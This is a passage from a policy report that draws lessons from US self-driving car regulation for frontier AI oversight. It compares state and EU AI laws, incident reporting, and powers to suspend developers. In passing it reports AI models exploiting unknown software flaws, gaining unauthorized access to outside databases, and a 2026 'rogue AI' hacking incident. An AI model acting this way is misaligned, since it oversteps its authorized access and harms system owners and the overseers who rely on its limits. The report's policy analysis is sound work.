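Robles overstated the conclusion in the university's announcement, saying "States don't compete". Snyder described Michigan's rivals as competitors when he signed the state's law, and Arizona officials publicly welcomed Uber from California. The interviews focused particularly on chief information officers, who are more likely to meet their counterparts in other states than to court companies. Governors do much of the courting. Also, few officials would want to tell a researcher that they had weakened a safety rule to attract business.

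The study also examines why states adopt policies, not why they loosen them. A state could learn from its neighbors how to write a self-driving law, then loosen it to attract a company. And if officials learned partly from companies, some of what the study counts as learning may have been lobbying.

The Business and Politics article, which Robles and Mallinson also helped write, gives competition a larger role but doesn't test that claim. Mallinson and colleagues compared state laws from 2010 to 2023 in a database and found large differences in rules on topics such as insurance, licensing, operators and testing. Eighteen states had authorized tests on public roads by law, often with conditions such as a human ready to take control, and only five had addressed the privacy of vehicle data. If all states had been racing to the bottom, their rules should have become more alike. But many states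 may have had little reason to compete because they never expected to attract self-driving companies.

A third study, *Deciphering Autonomous Vehicle Regulations with Machine Learning* (2024), looked for characteristics of states whose laws made a backup driver optional. It started with 55 characteristics of 48 states and compared 10 kinds of statistical model. The most important factors included the state's Democratic electoral votes, port traffic, population density and road deaths, each adjusted for the state's size or population.

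None of those factors measures whether a rival state had already loosened its rules, so the results neither support nor refute the idea that states competed to loosen them. Some of the patterns may also be coincidences, because the analysis included more characteristics than states. The data are from 2021, and conditions that year cannot have influenced laws passed earlier, such as Michigan's.

Lawmakers often believe they are competing with other states, according to The Regulatory Review, but Mark Kopko of Pennsylvania's transport department wanted states to coordinate so that vehicles could cross their borders easily. A state gains little from attracting a trucking company whose trucks must stop at the border. A group of transport agencies and universities from several states helped organize a trip in which a self-driving truck followed a human-driven one from Pittsburgh to Detroit and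 back.

Advocates encourage imitation as well. The Goldwater Institute urges other states to consider the "Arizona Model". In Maryland, testimony for a 2025 bill included *25 States Where Substantially Similar Authorizations are Law*, a list that grouped California and Arizona together despite their very different requirements. A legislator who relied on the list could copy Arizona's rules while believing they were much like California's.

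### The race with China

At the national level, supporters of looser rules cite competition with China. In April 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy invoked a race with China to argue for simpler reporting and faster commercial use. In 2026, the federal government still aimed to reduce regulatory barriers and reinforce American leadership, according to the *Guide to Autonomous Vehicles in the US*.

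Writing for the Heritage Foundation, Loyola argues that leadership in self-driving cars will help determine global power, as Ford's Model T helped make the United States a superpower. He thinks the United States is still ahead, but that China is moving faster towards policies that favor the technology. He wants a national market large enough for companies to produce at scale and cut their costs.

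This differs from competition between states because American officials worry that Chinese companies will improve faster and sell more cars abroad, not that a particular company will leave. Waymo is not threatening to move its San Francisco service to Shenzhen. Rules could still affect this competition, because companies learn from driving on real roads and need customers to pay for development.

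However, China's rules are not looser in every respect. An American official who wanted to match China could cite the gradual removal of safety officers in Beijing and Guangzhou to argue for more supervision.

The need for a large national market is a better argument for common rules than for weak ones. Companies could build one car for the whole country just as easily under a strict federal standard as under a lenient one, if the standard were clear and states accepted cars that met it.

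## What can oversight of frontier AI learn from this history?

Several authors have used self-driving cars as a guide to regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some expect states to take the lead on regulation, while others want Congress to stop them.

### What others have concluded

Mallinson and colleagues argued in 2023 that states would shape American AI policy, using state rules on self-driving cars as their main example. They expected gridlock in Congress to leave AI policy to the states, which could try out rules, learn from each other's failures and pass ideas up to the federal government. They wanted researchers to compare the results of different state rules, and did not claim that the self-driving rules had worked. They also thought a technology this complicated might need federal standards.

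They also warned about older laws written without AI in mind. Most states require a license to locate objects precisely with lidar, a laser sensor. States could use such rules against self-driving cars, which do this as they drive. Rules on debt collection or medical discussions could similarly apply to chatbots.

States acted before Congress on frontier AI, but their laws have not so far formed the kind of patchwork that Mallinson and colleagues found for cars. California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed their approach as the basis for a national standard and calls it "reverse federalism".

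Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw a very different lesson in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. They think Congress should bar states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading AI models. In 2017 Congress failed to pass two bills that would have set national rules for self-driving cars and overridden some state ones. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and they argue that introducing self-driving cars earlier would have saved many of them.

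They are right that delay can lead to deaths, but they overstate what anyone knew in 2017. The studies available then covered Google's cars with safety drivers on board. Fleet size also limited how many lives the cars could save. At the 2013 national death rate, human drivers covering all the driverless miles Waymo had completed by June 2026 would have been in crashes that killed about three people. To prevent 400 deaths a year, about 1% of the national total, cars that never killed anyone would have to drive about 37 billion miles a year, or 135 times Waymo's total.

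Frazier and Thierer also write that "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance". A government that follows this principle has to collect results, which Arizona did not do.

IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues for stronger regulation. It lists four crashes caused by faulty software and says that human error has moved from the driver's seat to the programming, where it is harder to find. It also predicts that companies will cut corners without enough regulation and clear industry standards. The crashes are good evidence of hidden errors but weaker support for regulation, because three of the four involved Pony.ai and Cruise, which held California permits.

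People also disagree about whether a comparison with human drivers is enough. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier presents the objection that a drug company cannot excuse a death in a cancer trial by pointing out that patients die of cancer anyway. He finds both sides compelling.

### Frontier AI rules in December 2026

Early proposals for regulating frontier AI were closer to a permit system than the later laws were. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and standard procedures for releasing a model according to its assessed risk. OpenAI openly advocated licenses for powerful models that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

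In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill that would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The state then passed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to KPMG.

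According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. These duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

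The table compares SB 53 with the other main rules. Only California's law and the EU's were already in force among the four statutes.

| Rules | Start | Permit | Check before release | Incident reports | Power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | None | Developer assesses its own model | Usually within 15 days | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | None | Developer assesses its own model | Within 72 hours | None |
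| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; audits and frameworks in January 2028 | None | Developer's assessment; yearly outside audit of compliance | Within 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | None | Developer must evaluate the riskiest models | Within 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Commission can seek withdrawal |
| US federal government | June 2026 | None | Voluntary access for government testers | None | Export controls only |

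Illinois has the strongest outside check of the three states. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says it was the first state to require independent auditors, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit one of the law's most distinctive features. But the auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, which is different from testing whether its model is safe. Companies must publish the audit reports with sensitive parts removed, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats, who also give the 72-hour deadline for incidents. (CSIS lists 15 days.)

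Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations and to others that the AI Office designates. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report incidents and protect them from cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice adds outside evaluation, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

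The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them with fines a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly to separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

The US federal government has no mandatory test for frontier AI models. After Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, a White House official said future models might be released only "after they've been proven safe". But the order that followed in June set up only voluntary access for government testers. Five companies also have testing agreements with a federal center.

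Federal preemption of state AI laws remained unsettled in late 2026. Congress had dropped a proposed ten-year ban on such laws in 2025, and that December President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a later House proposal, which a safety group said did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center was still contesting federal attempts at preemption on November 29.

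### Rules loosened before they applied

In self-driving cars, California loosened some requirements while they were still drafts, such as the outside driving test. Something similar has happened with AI.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed it in December on condition of changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers no longer have to publish a safety plan before releasing a model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million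 to $1 million.

California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill was weaker after lobbying by technology companies. That alone does not show that every deletion was a mistake. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the changes from the vetoed SB 1047 satisfied some critics but not all.

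Colorado went further and rewrote a law before it took effect. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, rather than frontier models. Almost everyone involved soon agreed that the law needed changes, but legislators could not agree on which changes to make in 2025, so they postponed it to June 2026.

In spring 2026 the law's main sponsor introduced a bill to rewrite it completely. According to MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands*, the bill as introduced would drop the duties to assess a system's impact and run a risk management program, and would leave discrimination to existing laws. Companies would still have to disclose information about training data and a system's limits, and tell people when a system helped decide their case.

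Industry groups had called the original duties vague and onerous, and even supporters thought key parts needed work. But Colorado never applied the duties, so it had no practical evidence of which ones were too costly or which ones protected people. The state could have tested the disputed duties on a few large companies first.

### Promises that companies can change

Most of what resembles a permit system for frontier AI is in the companies' own policies. In September 2023, developers began publishing rules on how they would test models for severe risks and what protections they would add, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Sixteen companies promised to publish such rules at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later.

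Anthropic's policy had included a commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This worry about competition is reasonable, and it also led officials in Michigan and Arizona to advertise their light rules. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment, and a commitment that lapses under competitive pressure offers little protection when that pressure is greatest.

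Critics raised the decision again in November. In a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web, and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

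So a company can slow down without a binding promise, as Uber did when it stopped its tests the day after the Tempe crash, before Arizona's governor suspended them. But Anthropic chose how long to delay and will judge for itself when its filters are good enough. California's law makes developers publish their frameworks and explain major changes, but it does not require a framework to include a pause.

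### Write the conditions for the next step early

Mallinson, Frazier and the other authors write mainly about which government should make the rules and how cautious it should be. The history of self-driving permits also suggests five narrower lessons about how a regulator should make decisions. These lessons are this report's inferences, not the authors' conclusions.

One lesson is to write the conditions for each step before companies are ready to take it. California's utilities commission put off setting performance targets in 2020 and still had none when it voted on two companies' expansion in 2023. The California DMV did better with heavy trucks, because it set the test mileage required for driverless service before any company could apply.

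Colorado and New York show that early conditions may not last. Regulators can make them harder to drop by requiring a public explanation and some evidence for any change.

The lesson also depends on a regulator controlling the next step. A car company testing on a closed track mostly endangers its own staff, and it needs permission to go further. An AI developer can put a new model to work inside the company, writing software or doing research, long before it applies for any approval. If the model has internet access, it can also cause harm outside the company. A condition that applies only at public release would therefore come too late for some risks.

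California's law partly deals with this by requiring developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues that rules should go further and cover a developer's activities as a whole, including how it guards against sabotage by insiders. For frontier AI, the first condition should probably apply to internal use.

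### Settle what counts as a pass

California's DMV dropped its third-party driving test because there were no common pass-or-fail criteria. A few track exercises that any competent system should pass would have kept a minimum standard in place while the agency worked on harder ones.

This problem is worse for frontier AI, because regulators have no agreed human benchmark for it. They can compare a robotaxi's injury crashes per mile with those of human drivers. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, they would need to compare what people can do with and without the model. The result would depend on who the people are and what other tools they have, and nobody can safely run the full experiment, in which people try to make the weapon.

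A precise criterion can also measure the wrong thing. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws. Mythos was not among them, although its abilities had alarmed the White House a month earlier. Either it used less computing power than the threshold, or outsiders could not estimate how much it used. In both cases, computing power is a poor stand-in for danger, though it is still a simple way to exclude small developers.

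AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that required transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against fixing one permanent test, but a regulator could still publish which results on each current test would worry it, and update the list every few months. Companies would then know in advance which results would lead to more questions, even if passing did not prove a model safe.

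### Ask for rates as well as counts

Federal crash reports did not include mileage, and neither did San Francisco's reports of blocked fire engines, so regulators could not use them to calculate how often incidents happened per mile. The new AI laws could repeat this mistake because they require reports of individual incidents. Ten cases of a model breaking into a computer system would be more worrying in ten thousand tasks than in ten billion.

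A regulator could ask how many tasks of each type a model's agents completed and how many times they broke a rule. It would also need to define a task the same way for every company, because companies could otherwise lower their rate of violations per task by splitting the work into smaller pieces. California's disengagement reports failed partly because they lacked such definitions.

Rates are much less useful for catastrophes. A regulator would need about 300 model releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1% per release, by the same rule that gave 275 million miles for road deaths. A 1% risk of mass deaths would still be far too high, and the calculation assumes that all the models are equally risky, when each new one may be more capable than the last.

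Regulators therefore need reports on smaller failures that could lead to large ones. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, write that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission. They want California to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI.)

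SB 53 did not cover an OpenAI hacking incident in 2026, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). As with the fire engines, the reporting rules left out an important kind of failure, and officials had to learn about it some other way.

### Keep a power to stop one developer

The DMV's ability to suspend Cruise without stopping Waymo was one of the strongest parts of California's system. The DMV could also restrict a permit without suspending it, and in 2026 this narrower power let it remove Waymo from freeways within six days.

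None of the three state AI laws gives regulators a comparable power. Their fines are small for the largest developers, and losing permits mattered far more to Cruise than fines did. The nearest American example is a federal directive of June 12, 2026, which blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It showed that the government could act quickly against one company's models. But it relied on export controls, which concern who gets the technology, so it is a poor precedent for dealing with a product that is unsafe for everyone.

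Suspending an AI developer may not stop people from using its model, because the model can be copied. When the DMV suspended Cruise, the cars stopped carrying passengers. But if a developer has published its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, anyone can keep running a copy in another country. Thieves can do the same with stolen weights. A suspension would work best against a model that runs only on the developer's computers. For other models, the regulator would have to act before release.

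Stopping one company also doesn't teach the others what went wrong. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* criticizes the United States for treating each robotaxi company's failures as that company's problem. It contrasts this with aviation, where investigators in Brazil and France shared what they learned from one crash and hundreds of airlines changed their training and equipment. An AI regulator could similarly warn every developer when it restricts one of them.

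### Make regulators explain themselves

California law required the DMV to publish its reasons and answer comments, so anyone can see that it cited no crash rate to justify allowing driverless tests. Arizona's governor had no such duty, and the public knows about his staff's dealings with Uber mainly from emails that reporters obtained.

By publishing its reasons, the DMV gave critics something specific to challenge and let later officials see what their predecessors had not known, though it still made weak decisions. New York's financial regulator will have a chance to publish its own reasons when it writes rules under the RAISE Act.

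Fully explaining a regulator's decision about frontier AI can be dangerous. If a government blocked a model because the model had found a flaw in widely used software, publishing the details would help attackers exploit the flaw before anyone fixed it. Publishing crash data rarely creates this problem. Regulators could publish the decision, the type of risk and the standard they applied, and show the technical evidence to a legislative committee or an independent reviewer. Illinois will do something similar with its redacted audit reports, although those will explain the auditors' conclusions rather than the state's.

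When a federal center tests a model under a voluntary agreement with its developer, the company still decides whether to release it, so there may be no official decision to explain. The government could at least say which models it tested and whether it finished testing before release.
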